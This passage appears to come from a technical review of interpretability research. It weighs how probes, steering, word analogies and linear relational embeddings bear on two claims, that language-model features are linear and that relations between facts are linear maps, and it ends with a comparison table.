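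These results concern relational linearity. Causality tests whether the inverted map can change one object into another, so the study also bears on writing directions for objects such as "trumpet" and "guitar". But truth and sentiment aren't objects of any of the 25 relations, and the results don't imply that a concept acquires a direction once it has occurred a thousand times. The study doesn't establish that frequency causes linear maps to form either, because it didn't vary the training data. Models also recall common facts better, and in the final OLMo model causality and accuracy on the facts differed by only 11 percentage points on average.

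The relation between a star and its constellation is an exception. OLMo-7B names the constellation correctly 84% of the time when given five examples, but causality is only 44%, and the stars and their constellations occur together only about 21 times on average. The model could be retrieving the answer with a non-linear procedure, or the derivative method could be missing a linear one, as it did for several of the properties that Valer and colleagues could read with a trained probe.

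### Citations in both directions

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, cites the relation maps of Hernandez and colleagues as "reinforcing the plausibility of a linear-direction account". The direction separates reasoning problems from factual questions in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The inference fails because a map from musicians to instruments gives directions for instruments, and the difference between a reasoning problem and a factual question isn't an object of any relation that Hernandez and colleagues tested.

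The experiment doesn't depend on the citation. On 400 examples, a single direction classified held-out prompts with 99.75% accuracy. A classifier that used only the words in each prompt reached 96%, so much of what the direction detects may be vocabulary. Nabi then compared the model with a version trained with reinforcement learning on maths problems. The two kinds of prompt were still perfectly separable, but the direction had changed. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged about 0.45. A property can therefore stay linearly readable while the vector used to read it changes.

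*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, introduces the hypothesis that concepts are directions and then cites an "all-or-none" theorem for "the universality of these features". The theorem that Marconato and colleagues proved under this name is about relational linearity, so it only partly supports the survey's claim. A relation that is linear over a set of answers also gives a linear probe for those answers, so the theorem carries over to reading directions. It carries over only in part to directions defined by word pairs, because parallel differences are guaranteed to stay parallel only in the part of the space that affects the model's probabilities. The survey notes that the theorem holds under specific conditions, but doesn't mention that it applies differently to the two kinds of direction.

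Researchers also cite failures to find a linear relation map as evidence against linear features. Merullo and colleagues write that the uneven success of relation maps complicates the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues list "company CEO" and other rare relations as "Representation not found". That is a fair report of their search, but it doesn't show that the model has a feature with no direction. Nearly every company has its own chief executive, so "is run by this person" is true of about one company in the dataset, and there is hardly any shared property for a direction to represent. The low score is evidence only about the relation map, and even for that it is weak.

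Conversely, Valer and colleagues present linear probes for tense, language and truth, which are evidence of feature linearity, as tests of relational linearity. This inference is sound because the probes choose from a fixed list of answers, and in that case the two claims coincide. Valer and colleagues also say that their definition is a special case of a more general one. But they introduce the subject with the stronger idea that a linear map can predict the unembedding of "trumpet" from the representation of Miles Davis, which probes with a fixed list of answers don't test.

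Ravfogel and colleagues also argue from feature linearity to relational linearity. They suggest that if a subject's embedding contains the answer to each relation as a linearly decodable component, this could supply the "missing theoretical basis" for the maps of Hernandez and colleagues. The conclusion follows from that premise, but the two groups fitted their maps to different targets. Hernandez and colleagues used the hidden state from which the model predicts the object, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues used the object's unembedding. The two maps can therefore differ even if both rank "trumpet" first.

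Some feature vectors represent relations. *From Stories to Features* lists the identity of an in-context task, along with sentiment and refusal, among the things for which researchers have found linear structure. The task might be, for example, to give the capital of each country in a list. A direction for this task could encode which relation to apply, while the model's later, non-linear layers find the capital. Finding that direction would be good evidence for a feature, but it would not show that "capital of" is an affine map.

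### What each kind of evidence supports

Success on a cross-relation test, such as those of Christ and colleagues, is closer to evidence for a shared feature. It is easy to cite as evidence for relational linearity instead, because these tests use relation maps throughout.

| Evidence | For feature linearity | For relational linearity | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word analogies | One vector that changes the concept in each pair of words | A translation, mainly where each subject has its own object | Whether that vector also reads the concept; relations with shared objects |
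| Linear probes, on new examples | A reading direction | A map over a fixed list of answers, if the property answers a question about the subject | Whether the model uses the direction; answers outside the list |
| Steering | A writing direction, if specified other properties stay the same | Little, unless the edit comes from inverting a relation map | Whether a linear readout exists; how the model computes the answer |
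| LREs, on new subjects | Reading directions for the relation's objects | An affine map that reproduces the model's top token | Properties that are not objects of the relation; whether features add |
| Cross-relation tests | A readable property that several relations share | One map that serves more than one relation | Whether shared meaning or shared first tokens explain the transfer |
| Circular features | Directions for single values, but not one direction for the whole concept | A linear map for regular steps around the circle | Whether the model rotates the circle or computes the answer another way |
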